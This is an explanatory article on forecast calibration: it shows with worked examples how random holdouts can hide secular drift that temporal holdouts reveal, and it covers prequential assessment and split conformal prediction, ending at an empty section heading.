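# Testing forecasts on later data: how temporal and random holdouts differ when conditions drift

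## Calibration, held-out data and slow change

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, central banks for inflation, and doctors for a patient's survival of an operation. A single outcome cannot show whether the forecast was good, since it sometimes rains on days with a 10% chance of rain. Over many such days, however, it should rain on about one in ten. Statisticians call this agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies calibration, and they usually check it on data held out while building the model. The choice of held-out data matters when conditions are slowly changing in one direction, because a model can be well calibrated on a random sample of the last twenty years and poorly calibrated on the next five.

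(Hydrologists also use "calibration" for adjusting a model's parameters to data. That is a separate job, and "fitting" is the plainer word for it.)

### What it means to be calibrated

Dawid defined calibration with weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain at about 30%, and the same agreement holds at every other value. In symbols, P(event | forecast = p) = p for every p. The definition also applies to classifiers that report a confidence with each answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

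A forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, is a whole distribution, which people often shorten to a prediction interval. Dawid gives the example of a 75% chance that the day's maximum temperature in Denver will fall between 63 and 67 °F. 75% intervals like this are calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of them contain the actual maximum.

Calibration is a fairly easy test to pass. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would pass it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed the same thing in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. One artificial forecaster knew the current state of the weather, and another ignored it and issued the long-run distribution each time. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% and 90.7% of rounds, so calibration hardly distinguishes them.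 But the second forecaster's intervals averaged 4.65 units wide, against 3.29 for the first. Gneiting and his co-authors call this narrowness sharpness, and they advise forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

### Four ways to measure it

Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. In 80 cases it gives a probability of 10%, and 12 of those events happen. In the other 20 cases it gives 60%, and 8 happen.

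The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events that happened divided by the number forecast, which is the sum of the probabilities. Here the forecasts add up to 8 + 12 = 20 events and 20 occurred, so the ratio is 1, the ideal value. If 25 had occurred, the ratio would have been 1.25, and the forecasts would have been too low overall. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, and the ratio was 1.23.

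A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. In the made-up example, the 10% forecasts were too low (15% of those events happened) and the 60% forecasts were too high (40% happened). The calibration slope detects such errors. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts, where the log-odds of a forecast p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The forecast log-odds of the two groups differ by 2.60, but the observed log-odds differ by only 1.33, so the slope is 0.51. Any slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give the example of a predicted risk near 100% for a group of patients in which 75% have the event, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do.

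The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

For the 100 forecasts this comes to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes ECE as the measure that scientific publications usually report. But its value depends on how the analyst draws the bins, as Van Calster and colleagues note. It also uses absolute gaps, so it would be 0.08 whether the forecasts ran high or low. The direction of the error matters a lot when the concern is a slow trend, so the observed-to-expected ratio, which shows that direction, is often more useful.

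Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals, measures how well the intervals are calibrated. If 82 of 100 outcomes land inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 82% and the intervals are too narrow. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) recommends comparing stated and actual coverage as a simple check. In a test of three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm, Gneiting and colleagues found that the 90% intervals covered between 88.4% and 90.4% of outcomes. One method's 50% intervals covered 55.6%, so they were somewhat too wide. Like ECE, coverage doesn't show the direction of errors. Ten misses in a hundred give the correct coverage for 90% intervals even if all ten fell on the high side.

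### Perfect ranking, bad probabilities

Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well forecasts rank cases that have the event above those that do not. Discrimination is usually measured with the c-statistic, also known as the AUC (area under the curve). Among all possible pairs of one case with the event and one without, it is the share in which the case with the event had the higher forecast. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

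| Day | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2% | 50% | dry |
| Tuesday | 3% | 60% | dry |
| Wednesday | 5% | 70% | dry |
| Thursday | 94% | 80% | rain |
| Friday | 96% | 90% | rain |

A and B both score a perfect 1 because each gives the rainy day a higher chance of rain than the dry day in all six pairs. But A's forecasts add up to 2.0 rainy days and B's to 3.5, when there were two. Five days are too few to conclude that either forecaster is miscalibrated. If the same pattern continued for 500 days, though, B's forecasts would add up to 350 rainy days when there were 200, and all hundred days given a 70% chance of rain would have been dry. A farmer who stays home whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 40% would miss two of every five days using A's forecasts and all five using B's.

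The c-statistic cannot detect this, because it uses only the order of the forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although doctors would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive surgery. The opposite failure exists too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, considers a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% and is right about both frequencies. Such a person is perfectly calibrated and of little use. (With equal numbers of each forecast, the AUC works out at 0.60.)

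Some decisions need only a ranking. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds can give them to the ten patients with the highest forecasts, whatever the exact probabilities. In most decisions, though, the user acts when the probability passes a threshold, which reflects a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Surgeons who treat a tumour as malignant at 10% accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer they treat properly. If only 2% of tumours with a 10% forecast are malignant, the ratio at that threshold is 49 to one instead of the nine to one the surgeons accepted.

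Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would have selected 110. Choosing the model by AUC would therefore have meant selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that medical machine-learning papers omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

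### Why forecasters hold data back

A model that is flexible enough learns chance patterns in its data along with the real ones, which statisticians call overfitting, and its forecasts on new cases then tend to be too extreme. Bedford and colleagues warn that testing a model on the data used to develop it will probably make both its discrimination and its calibration look better than they are. The analyst therefore reserves some cases, called a holdout, fits the model on the rest, and scores it on the holdout. There are several ways to choose a holdout.

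With a record that runs from 2000 to 2019, an analyst can create a random holdout by drawing, say, a fifth of the cases at random from all twenty years. Every year then supplies cases for both fitting and testing. Cross-validation repeats this process so that each case serves once as a test case. For a temporal holdout, the analyst fits the model only on 2000 to 2015 and tests it on the most recent years, 2016 to 2019. The result depends heavily on conditions in those four years, so a rolling origin repeats the test from several cut-off dates. The analyst fits the model through 2009 and tests it on 2010–11, then fits it through 2011 and tests it on 2012–13, and so on until the fifth test, on 2018–19. Each test uses a model fitted only to data that a forecaster could have had on the cut-off date.

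Medical researchers also distinguish between internal validation, which uses data from the same population as the fitting data, and external validation, which uses people from another place, period or setting. A random split is a form of internal validation. The ADNEX test was external because the developers had fitted the model on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women in the test joined between 2015 and 2019. The model had a strong AUC of 0.91 but greatly underestimated the number of cancers. It is unclear whether the passage of time caused the underestimate, since the later patients may have differed in other ways.

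Many calibration methods rest on an easily overlooked assumption that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues state this assumption before describing ways to correct a network's probabilities. Random assignment makes it reasonable for a random holdout, but nothing similar supports it for the years after the record ends.

### Slow change, seasons and breaks

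Secular drift is slow, persistent change in one direction in the process being forecast. ("Secular" has its older sense here, of something that unfolds over an age.) For example, a hospital's rate of a certain complication might fall from 10% in 2000 to 6% in 2019, dropping a little nearly every year. Seasonality is a repeating pattern, such as a rate of 12% each winter and 8% each summer. It is much easier to handle, because twenty years of records contain twenty winters and the next one will probably resemble them. A sudden break is a one-time shift, such as a rate that stays at 10% until the hospital adopts a new surgical technique in March 2012, then stays at 6%. Data from after the break reflect the new rate, so an analyst who identifies the date can discard the earlier data.

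When conditions drift, the past contains no example of next year's conditions, and there is no date after which the data are safe to use. In practice, drift can be hard to tell apart from other kinds of change. For example, a sixty-year cycle looks just like drift in a twenty-year record.

A forecaster can still be calibrated when conditions drift. Dawid stressed that his criterion does not need repeated trials under constant conditions, so forecasts that change with the climate can meet it. Some stricter definitions do need stability. Marginal calibration, as Gneiting and colleagues define it, requires the long-run average of the forecast distributions to equal the long-run distribution of outcomes, and they link the existence of that long-run distribution to a stable climate. In one of their examples, the mean of a quantity rises by one unit at every step. A forecaster who issues exactly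 the right distribution each time still fails the definition, because the average of those distributions never settles.

The type of change also matters. A model turns inputs (a patient's age, test results, history) into a probability, and the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between inputs and outcome may change.

Suppose first that more of the patients are older, but a 70-year-old with given test results runs the same risk as before. A model that estimated the risk correctly for every kind of patient stays calibrated. Few models are that accurate, and a model that misjudges the risk for 80-year-olds will make that error more often as they become more common.

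Now suppose the disease becomes rarer, falling from one patient in five to one in nine, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. The base-rate odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that patient's evidence, so everyone's odds halve. A patient to whom the old model gives 50% now has a one-in-three chance of being sick. Every forecast is too high, but the ranking of patients is as good as before, so the AUC stays the same and does not reveal the error.

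The relation can also change in less orderly ways. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) mention in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Over ten years, European clinics had been trying to transfer fewer embryos at a time, and better freezing led them to store more embryos for later use. A couple of a given age and history may then have a different chance of a birth than the old records suggest, and adding more records from the earlier period would not correct the estimate.

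Real records mix these changes, and the base rate alone is a poor guide to what has happened. The same article describes a model for blocked coronary arteries that was fitted on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. Other researchers then tested it in Innsbruck on 4,888 patients, 44% of whom had the condition. The higher base rate alone would have made the forecasts too low, but they were too high and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Either the relation between inputs and outcomes differed between the two groups, or the model had been inaccurate from the start. An analyst comparing two decades rather than two places can face the same ambiguity, and must also wait longer to detect some changes than others. New inputs are visible the day a patient arrives, but a change in the relation can't be detected until the outcomes are known, which takes ten years for a ten-year risk.

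A random holdout therefore estimates how well the model would do on other cases from the same years as its training data. Most people who use forecasts want to know how well the model will do in future years, and a temporal holdout is an attempt to estimate that.

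## Why a random holdout can hide drift

When conditions drift, a model fitted to the whole record usually forecasts too low at one end of the record and too high at the other. A random holdout contains cases from both ends, so the errors cancel out and the model appears calibrated. Next year's cases all come after the record ends, so the errors run in the same direction and don't cancel out.

### How the errors cancel

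Divide the record into periods, such as years. Among cases with forecast p, the calibration error in period t is

d_t(p) = P(event | forecast = p, period t) − p

so a positive value means that the forecasts were too low. A random holdout pools the cases with forecast p from all periods, and therefore estimates an average:

D(p) = Σ w_t(p) × d_t(p)

Here w_t(p) is the share of those cases that come from period t. D(p) can be zero even if the forecasts were badly off in nearly every year.

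Fitting pushes this average towards zero. Suppose that, among the fitting cases to which a model gives 20%, the event happens 25% of the time. Raising those forecasts to 25% would improve the fit, so a flexible enough model will do it. If an analyst fits a logistic regression with an intercept by maximum likelihood, its probabilities for the fitting data add up to exactly the number of events in those data, regardless of when the events happened. Random held-out cases come from the same years in about the same proportions, so their forecasts match the event frequencies in the same way, apart from the effects of chance and overfitting.

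In a made-up example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, and its complication rate falls by 0.4 percentage points a year, from 10.0% in year 1 to 6.4% in year 10. A simple model forecasts the same rate for every patient, which is the average over the years used to fit it. An analyst draws a fifth of the patients at random as a holdout, about 200 from each year, and fits the model on the rest. The model forecasts a rate of 8.2%, or 164 complications among the 2,000 held-out patients, and about 164 occur.

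The model forecast 16.4 complications among the 200 held-out patients from each year, but about 20 occurred in year 1 and about 13 in year 10. The yearly forecasts range from 1.8 percentage points too low to 1.8 points too high, with an average absolute error of 1.0 point. The ECE of the whole holdout is still zero because it pools the cases in a bin before taking the absolute value, so the yearly errors cancel. An analyst who broke this random holdout down by year would see the drift, but the usual single score does not show it.

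The errors can also cancel separately at each level of risk, which is why d depends on p as well as t. For example, two equally large groups of patients might have forecasts of 20% and 5%. Over the record, the first group's true risk falls from 24% to 16% while the second group's rises from 3% to 7%. Both forecasts are right on average, so a random holdout shows no miscalibration in either group. In the final year, the observed-to-expected ratio is a fairly mild 0.92, but the calibration slope is only 0.60.

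### The last block and the next one

A temporal holdout tests the model only on later years, so errors from the early years can't cancel the later ones. In the hospital example, the analyst fits the model on years 1 to 8 and tests it on years 9 and 10. The model forecasts a complication rate of 8.6%, but the actual rate is 6.6%. The analyst then refits the model on all ten years and uses it for years 11 and 12. If the rate keeps falling at the same pace, it will be 6.0% in year 11 and 5.6% in year 12, averaging 5.8%.

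| | Fitting years | Test years | Forecast | Observed | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | 1–10, mixed | 1–10, mixed | 8.2% | 8.2% | 1.00 |
| Temporal holdout | 1–8 | 9–10 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 0.77 |
| Later use | 1–10 | 11–12 | 8.2% | 5.8% | 0.71 |

A short formula gives these gaps. Let the rate change by b each year, and let the model forecast the average of n fitting years for the h years that follow. The midpoint of the fitting years is (n + 1)/2, and the midpoint of the test years is n + (h + 1)/2. These midpoints are (n + h)/2 years apart. Since the rate moves by b in each of those years,

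gap = b(n + h)/2

This is 0.4 × (8 + 2)/2 = 2.0 points for the temporal holdout and 0.4 × (10 + 2)/2 = 2.4 points for later use.

So the temporal holdout revealed the problem but understated it by bh/2, here 0.4 points. When the analyst refits the model with the two held-out years included, n rises from 8 to 10 and the centre of the fitting data moves forward by only one year, while the years to be forecast move forward by two. Without the refit, the error would be larger, because the old model would still forecast 8.6% when the rate was 5.8%, a gap of 2.8 points.

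It also follows that a longer record makes this model worse. If the hospital had 20 years of data with the same yearly fall, the gap for the next two years would be 4.4 points instead of 2.4. A random holdout would still report a ratio of 1, and with twice as many test patients it would report it with more confidence. (The formula assumes equal numbers of patients each year. At a growing hospital, recent years count for more in the average, and the gap is smaller.)

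Future error can also be lower than the error on a temporal holdout. If the rate had stopped falling after year 10 and stayed at 6.4%, the refitted model's forecast would have been 1.8 points too high, compared with 2.0 points in the test. The temporal holdout measures error on the last block, and the user has to assume something about the next one. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010), a survey of methods for changing data, observes that designers most commonly assume the next case will come from the same source as the latest ones, though they rarely state this assumption. When drift is slow, the assumption is nearly true one step ahead but becomes less accurate further ahead.

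### Intervals that are wide enough for the past

Prediction intervals can fail in the same way. Suppose the yearly temperature at a weather station rises 0.02 °C a year for 40 years. Each year's temperature varies randomly around this trend, with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C. A forecaster ignores the trend and issues a fixed 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the record.

That interval extends 0.445 °C on either side of the record's average. In a random holdout it covers about 90% of years, as intended. But its coverage is only about 64% in the first and last years of the record, when the trend puts temperatures near the interval's edges, and over 99% in the middle. The forecaster has treated 40 years of warming as random variation. Someone who knew the trend could get the same coverage with an interval 0.49 °C wide instead of 0.89 °C.

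If the forecaster sets the interval from the first 30 years and tests it on the last ten, coverage is 44%. If they set it from all 40 years and use it for the next ten, coverage is 37%. These figures use the exact percentiles that the trend and noise imply, so they leave out the error of estimating percentiles from a few dozen years. Nearly all the misses in the next decade are on the warm side. As in the hospital example, the temporal holdout makes the problem clear but still overestimates future performance.

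The trend adds 0.02 °C a year, less than a seventh of the noise's standard deviation, so comparing two neighbouring years would not reveal it. Over the whole record it adds up to 0.78 °C, about five standard deviations. Formal coverage guarantees for intervals of this kind usually require past and future cases to be interchangeable, and a persistent trend breaks that condition even when each yearly step is tiny.

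### Filling gaps between known years

The hospital model failed because it was too rigid to follow the trend. A more flexible model can follow the trend closely and still fail, and its random holdout is even less informative.

Suppose the analyst gives the model a separate rate for each year, so that it forecasts 10.0% for patients in year 1, 6.4% for patients in year 10, and the right rate for every year in between. The model does very well on the random holdout, and breaking the results down by year no longer reveals errors that cancel in the overall average. But the model has no rate for year 11. If the software carries forward the last known rate, the forecast for the next two years is 6.4%, while the observed rate is 5.8%. If it uses the overall average instead, the forecast is 8.2%, as far off as the simple model's. The analyst cannot learn from the random holdout which of these will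 happen, because every year in it also appears in the fitting data.

Estimating a value between known points is interpolation, and estimating one beyond them is extrapolation. In *ML Validation and Data Leakage*, training slides for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Kuehnert warns that randomly splitting a time series amounts to interpolation. Beyond the last known point, a decision tree with the calendar year as an input treats every later year like the latest years it was trained on, while a straight line continues at the same slope. Camporeale (2019), in *The Challenge of Machine Learning in Space Weather Nowcasting and Forecasting*, lists the inability to extrapolate outside the range of the training data as a general weakness of data-driven models compared with physics-based models. That is a fair description of trees but too sweeping for a straight line.

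The same problem arises when models predict across space. *Prediction and Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (Watson, Reid and colleagues, 2020) examines models of air pollution during California's 2008 wildfires. Monitors at fixed sites recorded pollution on most days, and the researchers wanted to estimate it at places without a monitor. Under random cross-validation, the fitting data nearly always include other days from the same monitor as the test case. The test therefore measures the error in filling in missing days at known sites, which Watson and colleagues call imputation error. Filling in those days is easier than estimating pollution at places without a monitor.

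In their simulations, this made errors look much too small for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and for Kriging, a method that relies on correlations across space and time. It mattered less for linear regression, which is too rigid to use the extra information. When the team fitted models to the real ozone data one week at a time, most estimates of prediction error rose sharply in the second half of the study, possibly because of the fires. The random cross-validation estimates for the random forest stayed in about the same range throughout, so an analyst relying on them would have missed the deterioration.

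### Neighbours that are almost duplicates

Another problem appears even without a long-term trend. Many series have positive autocorrelation, so values close together in time resemble each other. A warm year often follows a warm year, and a hospital's patients in one week may share an outbreak, a surgeon or a faulty machine with patients in the next. A random holdout puts some of these similar observations in the fitting data and others in the test data.

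A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a series has no trend and a standard deviation of 1. Neighbouring years have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, and years k apart have a correlation of ρ^k. Assume normally distributed values and a forecaster who always makes the best possible estimate. The variance of the error is then

- (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) for a missing year when both neighbouring years are known
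- 1 − ρ^(2k) for a forecast k years ahead

The standard deviation of the error is 0.47 for the missing year, 0.60 one year ahead and 0.94 five years ahead. If the forecaster sizes 90% intervals for missing years, they will cover about 80% of outcomes one year ahead and 59% five years ahead. The intervals are too narrow, even though the process has not changed, because estimating a missing year is easier than forecasting a future one.

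Models that can memorise individual cases gain the most from near-duplicates. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) copied test cases into the fitting data in a large collection of datasets. With 10% duplicates, the scores of all six methods rose. The effect was weakest for naive Bayes, a rigid method, and strongest for decision trees, which can learn a rule for a single case.

Test data can also overlap with the data used to select a model's inputs, before anyone fits the final model. Bürger (2019), in *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction*, examined the India Meteorological Department's forecasts of when the monsoon reaches Kerala. The department had selected its inputs using data from 1975 to 2000, then tested the forecasts on 1997 to 2007, so four of the eleven test years were also in the selection period. Bürger argues that strong correlation from year to year in that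 region makes the effective overlap even larger.

The usual remedy is to leave a margin around each test case. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024) explains that when neighbouring values resemble each other, leave-one-out testing, which holds out a single case at a time, understates the error of models that overfit. If the dependence ends after a fixed distance, dropping enough neighbours from the fitting data can restore full independence. In the series above, the dependence fades but never reaches zero, so the analyst has to decide how much to tolerate, as *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* notes.

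*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reviews a related approach from ecology, which is to hold out whole blocks of neighbouring cases. Repeated counts of a population, or positions of a tagged animal, depend on one another in this way. Roberts and colleagues recommend blocks wherever such dependence exists, and found them nearly always more appropriate than random cross-validation for predicting new data.

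Neither margins nor blocks deal with drift by themselves. If the analyst holds out years 5 and 6 and drops years 4 and 7 as a margin, the model still learns from years on both sides. If the analyst repeats this along the whole record, the early and late errors of a rigid model will largely cancel again. To prevent that, the analyst must also remove everything later than the test block from the training data.

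Making tests harder in this way raises a serious objection. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) recounts an argument by Wadoux and colleagues that insisting on independence forces a model to extrapolate during the test when its real job may not require it. In their simulation of mapping, spatial cross-validation greatly overstated the error when the sampled points were spread randomly over the map. They are right about that task. A random holdout also suits someone reconstructing missing years in an old temperature record, who has known years on both sides of the gap. Forecasting does require extrapolation, because a forecaster never has data from after the date being forecast.

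### When the two holdouts agree

If nothing drifts and neighbouring cases are independent, the order of the data carries no information. The calibration error is then the same in every period, so random and temporal holdouts both estimate that same error. Roth used currency exchange rates as a control of this kind, reasoning that efficient markets leave no exploitable pattern over time, and found almost no difference between random and time-ordered tests.

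The holdouts can also agree under strong drift, provided the model describes the trend correctly and the trend continues. If the weather forecaster fits a straight line instead of using a fixed interval, the right margin for noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C is 0.247 °C either side of the line. Coverage is then about 89% in a random holdout, 86% when the last decade is held out, and 88% in the next decade. All three are slightly below 90% because the forecaster must estimate the line from limited data, and the margin doesn't allow for the error in that estimate. The temporal holdout now gives the lowest coverage because it leaves only 30 years of data for estimating the slope.

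But agreement is weak evidence that the trend will continue. Suppose the hospital's analyst fits a straight line to years 1 to 8. The line forecasts a complication rate of 6.6% for years 9 and 10, and the actual rate matches, so the model passes both tests. If the hospital has by then made all the easy improvements and the rate stays at 6.4%, the line will still forecast 5.8% for the next two years and 5.0% for the two after that.

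### Other reasons for a difference

A worse result on the temporal holdout than on the random one is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, because the two tests usually differ in several ways at once.

Temporal and random splits can also differ in the amount of fitting data. Holding out the last two years of ten leaves eight years to fit on, and a rolling origin leaves even fewer at its early cut-off dates. A smaller fitting set tends to produce a worse model whatever the order of the data. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) compares splits for models that estimate the chance that someone will click on an advertisement. The random split had 20% more fitting cases than the first temporal split. At a second cut-off date, where the sizes were nearly equal, the random split lost its advantage in ranking on the nearest test day. Liu concludes that part of the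 first difference may have come from size alone.

Analysts can control for the sizes of the fitting and test sets when they compare time-based and random splits. Roth ran a time-ordered test with a growing fitting set, repeated it with the same sizes after shuffling the rows, and attributed only the difference between the two results to time. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of datasets for testing models on tabular data, also includes a comparison of time-based and random splits that uses the same fitting-set and test-set sizes for both.

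A temporal holdout can also contain a different mix of cases from the data as a whole. The hospital from the previous section has no drift, but its complication rate is 12% each winter and 8% each summer. If the holdout is the last six months and they fall in winter, a model that forecasts the yearly average of 10% will look two points too low. Extending the holdout to a full year removes the problem.

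Some scores depend on the base rate even when calibration is perfect. In Liu's data, 18.1% of advertisements led to a click on one Sunday and 15.2% on the following Tuesday. A forecaster who used each day's click rate as the probability of a click for every advertisement would be calibrated on both days, but would get a log loss (a penalty for putting low probability on what happened) of 0.47 on Sunday and 0.43 on Tuesday. On two later test days, the temporal models had a better log loss than the random ones, and Liu found that most of this reversal disappeared after adjusting for the base rate.

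A change in the base rate can be real drift. The forecasts are wrong whether or not it is, but the cause affects the remedy. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of loan defaults, models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071 to 0.081 on later loans. Recalibration reduced this to between 0.005 and 0.029, which fits a mismatch in the base rate and the scale of the probabilities better than a broad change in which borrowers default. The recalibration used outcomes from the test period, so no lender could have done it in advance.

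The same study shows why it helps to have a reference from the original period. Its random forests were already overconfident on loans from the original setting, where their calibration slope was about 0.58. Without that reference, their slope of about 0.64 on later loans might look like a symptom of drift.

A correction fitted on old data has the same weakness as a model fitted on old data. In *Split the Labor* (2026), the researchers tried to correct a model's probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve that maps forecasts to observed frequencies. They fitted the curve on the training period and applied it to a later test period, where it made the ranking of cases slightly worse. They attribute this to a shift in the base rate between the two periods. They tried only one method and did not fit it on the most recent data before the test, so this is weak evidence against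 recalibration in general. It does illustrate that a correction fitted on a random holdout cannot fix drift, because on average that holdout has no error to correct.

Finally, the difference may be due to chance. In the hospital example, the two-year temporal holdout contains 2,000 patients, so the observed rate of 6.6% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 2.0 points. With 100 patients a year instead of 1,000, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

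Adding more patients does not remove every kind of noise. A bad flu season affects everyone treated that winter, and a two-year test contains only two winters however large the hospital is. Liu's models forecast too few clicks on a Sunday and the Monday after it, then too many by Wednesday, so a one-day test could have shown forecasts that were too low or too high. Fitting also adds noise, because many models start from random settings. When Liu refitted one neural network from three starting points, its ECE on the random holdout ranged from 58% to 104% of its ECE on the temporal one. *TabReD* found that scores generally varied more between starting points on time-based tests than on random ones.

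Scoring two models on the same later cases can separate these causes, and Liu suggests doing this with a shared test day. In the hospital example, a model fitted on a random sample of all ten years forecasts 8.2% for patients in years 9 and 10, which is 1.6 points too high. A model fitted only on years 1 to 8 is 2.0 points too high. Testing only late patients therefore accounts for 1.6 points of the 2.0-point difference between the two holdouts, and fitting without them accounts for the other 0.4. For the model with a separate rate for each year, the first error would be zero, and the whole difference would come from leaving the late years out of the fitting data. The comparison distinguishes a model that averages over the trend from one that only fills gaps in it.

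### Dawid's prequential principle

A more basic argument for respecting the order of events doesn't depend on any particular kind of drift. Dawid set it out in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) as the prequential approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster sees the data up to today, forecasts the next outcome, sees that outcome, and repeats. At the end, someone compares all the forecasts with all the outcomes.

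Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, list "no peeping" as one of the ground rules, meaning that each forecast comes before its outcome. Under the prequential principle, an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually delivered and on what then happened. It should ignore the theory behind the forecasts and what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. A weather forecaster with no explicit model can therefore be judged as easily as a supercomputer.

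A random holdout breaks the first rule because it can forecast for a patient in year 3 using a model that has learned from patients in year 9, which nobody could have done in year 3. Cross-validation avoids the bias of using a case in its own forecast, but *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial for the NeurIPS conference, points to an indirect form of that bias, in which two cases each contribute to the other's forecast. When forecasts are made in sequence, the earlier case can inform the later one's forecast, but not the reverse.

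Suppose the hospital's model forecasts each year's rate, from year 2 onwards, as the average of all earlier years. It forecasts 10.0% for year 2, when the rate is 9.6%, and 8.4% for year 10, when the rate is 6.4%. With h = 1, the formula above gives an error of 0.2 points times the year number. Every forecast is too high, so the errors don't cancel, and their average over the nine forecasts is 1.2 points. The latest error, 2.0 points, is closer to the 2.2 points expected in year 11. With steady drift, the direction and growth of the errors are more useful than their average.

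Putting forecasts in time order doesn't rule out cancellation in every case. A forecaster who happened to say 8.2% every year from the start would be right on average over the ten years. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, describe a stricter requirement that deals with this. Write x_i for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and p_i for the forecast. Simple calibration requires

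(1/n) Σ (x_i − p_i) → 0

as the number of forecasts n grows. The stricter version requires the same of subsets of the forecasts, as long as the rule for choosing each subset does not use the outcomes it is about to test. "Every patient from year 6 onwards" is such a rule. The average rate in years 6 to 10 is 7.2%, so the constant forecast of 8.2% is a full point too high there. (Strictly, these are conditions on an endless sequence, and ten years can only suggest whether a forecaster would meet them.)

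In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called the principle "rather vague" and more of a "meta-principle". It still helps to show a weakness in temporal holdouts too. An analyst who fits a model on years 1 to 8 and tests it on years 9 and 10 is usually working after year 10. They may already know that complications fell, and may have chosen the inputs or the type of model with that in mind. The resulting forecasts use only old data, but nobody issued them at the time.

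## What can be guaranteed for prediction intervals under drift

A holdout shows how often a model's intervals covered past outcomes. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, uses held-out data to build intervals whose coverage is guaranteed in advance for any model and any error distribution. The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, and drift violates that assumption. Statisticians have since worked out how much of the guarantee still holds under drift.

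### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version takes four steps.

1. Fit a model on part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast each of n held-out cases, and record the size of each error, called a residual.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, sort the residuals, and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Attach that residual as a margin on both sides of every new forecast.

With 99 held-out days and a 90% interval, the margin is the 90th smallest residual. If that is 2.4 °C and tomorrow's forecast is 18 °C, the interval runs from 15.6 to 20.4 °C.

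This works because, when tomorrow's residual is added to the list to make 100, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. That requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The interval misses only if tomorrow's residual is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. A poor model has large residuals, so its intervals are wide, but they still cover 90% of outcomes.

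Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects the chances of the next. Exchangeability requires only that every ordering of the values be equally likely. The proof uses this property once, to show that every rank has the same probability.

Under drift, the latest case is not exchangeable with earlier ones. Drawing the held-out cases at random from the whole record makes them exchangeable with other cases from the same years, so the intervals would cover about 90% of those. That guarantee does not extend to future cases, which could not have been in the draw.

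Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed around zero, and their standard deviation grows by 0.1 a year, from 1.0 in year 1 to 1.9 in year 10. A large random holdout from those ten years gives a 90% margin of about 2.43, which covers 98% of outcomes in year 1 and 80% in year 10. If the standard deviation reaches 2.0 in year 11, coverage falls to 77%. Using residuals from only years 9 and 10 would widen the margin to 3.04 and raise coverage in year 11 to 87%, still below the 90% target.

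### A bound on the lost coverage

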